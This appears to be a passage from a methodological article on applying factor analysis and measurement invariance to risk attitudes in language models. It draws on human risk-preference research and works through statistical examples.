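With variances of 1 and unrelated remainders, the squared loading λ_i² is again the factor's share of the variance in test i, and two tests correlate at the product of their loadings:

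r_ij = λ_i × λ_j

Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, should correlate at 0.40.

In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher lets every test load on every factor and looks for a small number of factors that roughly reproduce the correlations between tests. In confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides in advance which loadings are zero and checks whether the correlations implied by the other loadings match the data. A structure found by exploring one data set needs a confirmatory test on another, because the search will have fitted some of the noise in the first.

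A bifactor model explains each score with a general factor and a narrower one, such as financial or health risk. Suppose every general loading is 0.5 and every narrower loading is 0.4. Two tests from the same domain then correlate at 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and two from different domains at 0.25. The general factor accounts for 25 percent of the variance in each score, but for 61 percent of the variance that the two factors explain together (0.25 / 0.41). Mistaking the 61 percent for a share of total variance makes the general factor look much stronger than it is.

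### A general risk factor in people

The usual human standard comes from *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), which used 39 measures of risk-taking from 1,507 people in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores for stated willingness to take risks (propensity), 9 came from behavioural tasks and 8 recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking. The table shows the average correlations after adjustment for age, sex and study centre.

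| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.20 |
| Frequency with frequency | 0.18 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.13 |
| Behavioural with behavioural | 0.08 |
| Behavioural with propensity | 0.06 |
| Behavioural with frequency | 0.03 |

Frey and colleagues fitted a bifactor model and found a general factor, which they call R, and seven specific ones. The specific factors concern health, finance, recreation, impulsivity, traffic, work and choices between lotteries.

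R's reported share of the variance depends on the model and on whether the share is of explained or total variance. The eight factors explain 31 percent of the variance in the 39 measures, and R accounts for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. In a stricter model with 13 measures, the factors explain 53 percent of the variance and R accounts for half of that, or about 27 percent of the total. The paper's discussion puts R at "about half of the explained variance", which fits the smaller model better. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* (Tisdall, Frey and colleagues, 2020) correctly cites the 61 percent figure as a share of explained variance. Reading that figure as a share of total variance would overstate R about threefold.

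R was very stable over six months. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures, their scores on R correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, compared with an average of 0.46 for the behavioural measures. Some of this stability is expected because averaging many measures reduces noise, but averaging does not guarantee it. The lottery factor also combines several measures, yet Tisdall, MacNiven and colleagues (2024), in *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, excluded it because its retest reliability did not exceed 0.5.

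R explains little or none of the variance in the behavioural tasks, which is its main limitation for research on language models. The stricter model contains no behavioural measures. The gap between questionnaires and tasks also remained after Frey and colleagues corrected the correlations for measurement error. In a brain-imaging study of 116 of the Berlin participants, Tisdall and colleagues found a non-significant correlation of −0.16 between a balloon task and a set of gambles, although people behaved fairly consistently within each task. Most risk studies of language models use gambles and similar tasks, so we should not expect a strong general factor in these studies even if the models reproduced the human structure perfectly.

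### Whether the general preference predicts behaviour

A stable factor may still predict behaviour poorly. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 people, mostly in Sweden, about 19 kinds of behaviour, including smoking, gambling, traffic violations and missed deadlines. They compared regression models for every combination of 16 predictors. Impulsivity was the strongest predictor, with a standardised coefficient of 0.34, followed by sensation seeking (0.20) and attraction to health risks (0.19). General risk preference predicted the behaviour on its own, but there was moderate evidence against including it alongside the other predictors.

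This result contradicts Frey and colleagues less directly than it may seem, because Asp and colleagues measured general risk preference with one short questionnaire rather than with R. The measures behind R include scales of impulsivity and sensation seeking, so Asp and colleagues were partly comparing one component of R with others. They also relied on self-reported behaviour and recruited participants through friends, Facebook groups and posters.

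*Beyond money*, by Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, does however provide some evidence for a general factor. Its 304 participants completed the DOSPERT questionnaire and made 120 choices between a sure payment and a gamble, one of which they played for real money. A general factor from the questionnaire predicted their risk premiums better than the investing factor did. The model was hierarchical, so the general factor affected answers only through the narrower factors. Adding the general factor raised the fit index from 0.56 to 0.87, still below the usual standard of 0.95. Answers about skydiving and cheating may therefore help predict people's financial choices, but a general factor estimated from a badly fitting model is weak support for using one in a different kind of respondent.

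### Why three tasks cannot test a one-factor model

With three tasks, a one-factor model has three loadings to estimate from three correlations. The loadings can nearly always be chosen to reproduce the correlations exactly, so the good fit is no evidence for a common factor. The factor's share of the variance in the first task is

λ₁² = (r₁₂ × r₁₃) / r₂₃

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, the study of drones, patients and portfolios, shows how unstable the result can be. The rank correlations below are calculated from the ranks of its six models.

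| Models included | Drone and triage | Drone and investment | Triage and investment | Factor's share of the drone task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 2% |
| Without Grok 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

For all six models, the share is 0.14 × 0.14 / 1.00, or about 2 percent. The one-factor model fits both rows perfectly, even though the drone task is almost unrelated to the factor when all six models are included and measures only the factor when Grok 4 is dropped. Dropping any one of the other five models instead would make the share zero.

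Three correlations rule out a single factor if their product is negative, because under one factor the product equals λ₁²λ₂²λ₃², where each λ is a task's loading. The three financial tasks that Ouyang and colleagues gave to 50 models have correlations of −0.06, 0.22 and 0.31, so no single factor reproduces them exactly. But sampling error could easily explain the negative sign. If the true value of the first correlation were 0.10 and the others were unchanged, one factor would explain 68 percent of the variance in the investment task but only 14 and 7 percent in the other two, so it would mostly reflect the investment score.

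A fourth task provides six correlations for four loadings, which leaves two predictions to test:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

If four tasks load on one factor at 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, there are three ways to split them into two pairs, and the product of the two pairs' correlations is 0.168 each time. If the third and fourth tasks also share an answer format that raises their correlation from 0.30 to 0.60, the first product doubles and the one-factor model no longer fits. Detecting this takes a reasonably large panel, because the change in correlation is about 2.6 standard errors with 50 independent models but only one standard error with ten.

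### What a factor found across models describes

A factor estimated from a panel of models describes how those models differ. It does not show that any one of them contains a corresponding mechanism, because a strong factor can appear even if no model in the panel uses a common process for its choices on different tasks.

Shared training can produce such a factor. Suppose a panel has ten models from each of two families, and one family averages two points higher on every task because its training data differ. Within each family, scores on different tasks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. Any two tasks then correlate at 0.50 across the panel, and a one-factor model with loadings of about 0.71 fits perfectly. The twenty models provide only one comparison between families, and the factor does not distinguish bolder from more cautious models within a family.

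Capability can have the same effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed benchmark results from a public leaderboard of open models. An ordinary factor model produced a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for model size. In Kearns's alternative model, size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and predicted results on new benchmarks more accurately than a model based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

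Risk tasks need a similar correction. If two tasks each correlate at 0.70 with capability, they will correlate at 0.49 with each other for that reason alone. If their observed correlation were 0.55, it would fall to only about 0.12 after controlling for capability.

Response style is the third possible source. Meyer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.61 between items on unbalanced tests. If the items load equally on one factor, this corresponds to loadings of 0.78, which many researchers would interpret as a strong trait factor rather than response bias. Because each model's bias was more stable within questionnaires or within tasks than between the two, the biases could also appear as specific factors in a bifactor analysis, and researchers could label them "stated risk" and "revealed risk".

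In the largest study of shared structure, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, emotion and well-being. They used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that captures the most variance. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance, a result that would not have been expected from human psychology. If the scores were unrelated, the first component would account for around 8 percent by chance in a panel of this size.

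Plisiecki and colleagues interpret the component partly as a willingness to claim human-like experiences, such as dizziness or grief, and call it the "Pinocchio dimension". Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced disagreement between them on some items, and a score that gave those items the most weight correlated at 0.86 with the component. Human raters also judged what 289 of the items were about. Items about inner life tended to go with high scores on the component, while socially desirable items were more strongly associated with low scores. Together, the six properties they rated explained 22 percent of the variation in how items related to the component, so much of its meaning remains unclear.

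The researchers scored each questionnaire by the strongest pattern in the models' own answers and dropped its other patterns, so the 47.1 percent describes those scores and not the individual answers. A habit of giving high ratings may have contributed to the component but cannot fully explain it, because ratings of some items fell as scores on the component rose. Model family does not explain it either. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, and two versions of Gemini 2.5 differed by a similar amount.

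To test whether a risk factor corresponds to something inside a single model, a researcher could train the model to be more cautious on one task and measure the change on the others. If one internal disposition governs all the tasks, the changes should be roughly proportional to the tasks' loadings on the factor. If only the trained task changes, the factor describes differences between models but doesn't explain how this model chooses.

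### Placing a model on a human scale

A questionnaire score for a model is often followed by a comparison with people, such as "more risk-seeking than the average adult". The comparison requires measurement invariance, the condition that the test relates to the trait in the same way in both groups. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write the answer to item i as

X_i = α_i + λ_i × ξ + ε_i

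where ξ is the trait, ε_i is noise and the intercept α_i is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Under the definition they use, the test is invariant if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Psychologists usually check this in steps, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What has to be equal in both groups | What it allows |
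|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Treating the test as having the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Comparing average scores |
| Strict | The variance of the noise | Treating differences in score variance as differences in the trait |

Suppose people's answers on a five-point risk questionnaire follow 3 + 0.8ξ, where ξ is the trait value and has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that a language model that tends to agree follows 3.6 + 0.8ξ. If the model's trait value is 0, its answers average 3.6, and a researcher who uses the human equation will infer a trait value of 0.75. The researcher will therefore place a model with an average risk attitude at about the 77th percentile of people.

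Balancing the items would cancel the intercept error but not the error from a difference in loadings. If the model's answers follow 3 + 0.2ξ, a very cautious model with a trait value of −2 averages 2.6. The human equation converts this average to a trait value of −0.5, which is only mildly cautious. A single intercept adjustment for all language models would not correct the intercept error, because the biases Meyer and colleagues found differ in size and direction from model to model.

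A human-like average score from a model is weak evidence that the test works. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages on a standard personality test lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item of a balanced test scores exactly 3, which is within that range.

The problem also arises outside questionnaires. The finding that six models cluster near the average of 100 people on the drone, triage and investment tasks depends on a danger rating of 60 having the same meaning whether it comes from a model or a person. Without a factor model, a researcher can still report that a model accepts a sure eight tokens more often than people do, because this describes only behaviour in one task. To infer that the model has a more cautious attitude than those people, the researcher needs invariance.

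*GYROval* describes a dispute in cross-cultural research in which some researchers call the strict requirement excessively restrictive for comparisons, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that violations distort the conclusions. Human surveys often fail the scalar test between countries. Small failures may well be tolerable when a study compares two human populations and can estimate how much the failures matter. The case for leniency is much weaker with language models, because their response bias can be larger than the differences in the trait.

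Invariance may also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its overall score considerably without making it more intelligent in general. Similarly, training on investment advice could change a model's answers to the financial items of a risk questionnaire without changing its other choices. The total score would then mean something different for that model than for the others in the panel.

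### Tests of structure in language models

Most tests of factor structure have used personality questionnaires, and Sühr, Peereboom and their colleagues found that models often fail even the configural step. Scores can also change with the language of the test. Contreras cites a study in which scores on translations of the same item differed by 5 to 20 percent and models refused nearly 30 percent of the questions on standard human scales.

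Claims that a model reproduces a human factor often rely on Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares two sets of loadings on the same items:

φ = Σ(λ_i × μ_i) / √(Σλ_i² × Σμ_i²)

A φ of 1 means the loadings are proportional, and researchers conventionally accept 0.85 as fair similarity. But φ can be high whenever all the loadings are positive. If three items load at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 in people and at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in models, φ is 0.86, even though the order of the items is reversed.

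*Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models simulating survey respondents on a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work. Their average congruence with people was 0.859, but randomised data averaged 0.764, and ten of the models did no better than chance, including one at 0.856. On a questionnaire about work performance, however, the models reproduced the human structure. The models' answers failed to separate related subscales in about two thirds of the pairs on average, compared with a third for people's answers.

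Training can bring a model's factor structure closer to the human one. Milano and Marocco trained small additions to two open-weight models on the answers and factor scores of 15,775 people. The artificial respondents reached a congruence of about 0.85 on items outside the training set and 0.80 on a second questionnaire. Descriptions of characters achieved roughly half as much on the first questionnaire. Milano and Marocco acknowledge some circularity, since they supplied the five factors and the correlations between them. Their respondents also correctly showed which traits go with grit and leadership, although the training included neither. These results support using such a system to imitate a human population, but they do not place either underlying model on a human scale, because the researchers supplied the trait values.

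None of these tests covers the risk attitudes of model versions. Meyer and colleagues come closest, since they gave 56 models much of the battery used to estimate R, but their paper focuses on consistency within each instrument rather than on whether one factor connects the instruments.

### What a convincing factor study would need

A study of model risk attitudes would need at least four tasks, and preferably more, with different scenarios and response formats, so that a shared format is not mistaken for a factor. Each narrower factor should have three or more tasks of its own so that it can be separated from the general factor. The study cannot simply copy the human design, because a bifactor model of 39 measures has at least 78 loadings and residual variances to estimate, more than the number of language models Meyer and colleagues tested.

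Researchers should balance the tasks for position and label, and include some gambles in which taking the risk lowers the average payoff. They should also measure general capability separately and include it in the analysis.

Related models are harder to deal with, because subtracting each family's average would remove the false factor in the two-family example but also any real risk attitude that a family's members inherited from shared training. Taking one model from each family avoids this but makes the panel much smaller. A reasonable compromise is to analyse the full panel, allowing for correlations within families, and then repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time. If the loadings change as much as the drone task's loadings do when Grok 4 is left out, the factor is not ready for use.

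The last requirement is to replicate the result on models that were not in the first analysis, ideally from developers outside the original panel. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pre-trained ones, and that nobody has settled what a representative sample would be. A random half of an existing panel is therefore a poor substitute for new models. The researcher should fix the loadings beforehand, estimate each new model's position on the factor from three or more tasks, and use that estimate to predict its score on a task it has not yet done.

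A company may not need a factor. Asp and colleagues treat their 19 behaviours as a formative index, a total that summarises what people do without assuming that one trait causes it. A bank could add up a model's risk-taking across the loan, trading and fraud decisions it plans to delegate, weighting each by the money involved. Low correlations between the tasks would not invalidate that total, but they would be a good reason not to use it to predict a fourth kind of decision.
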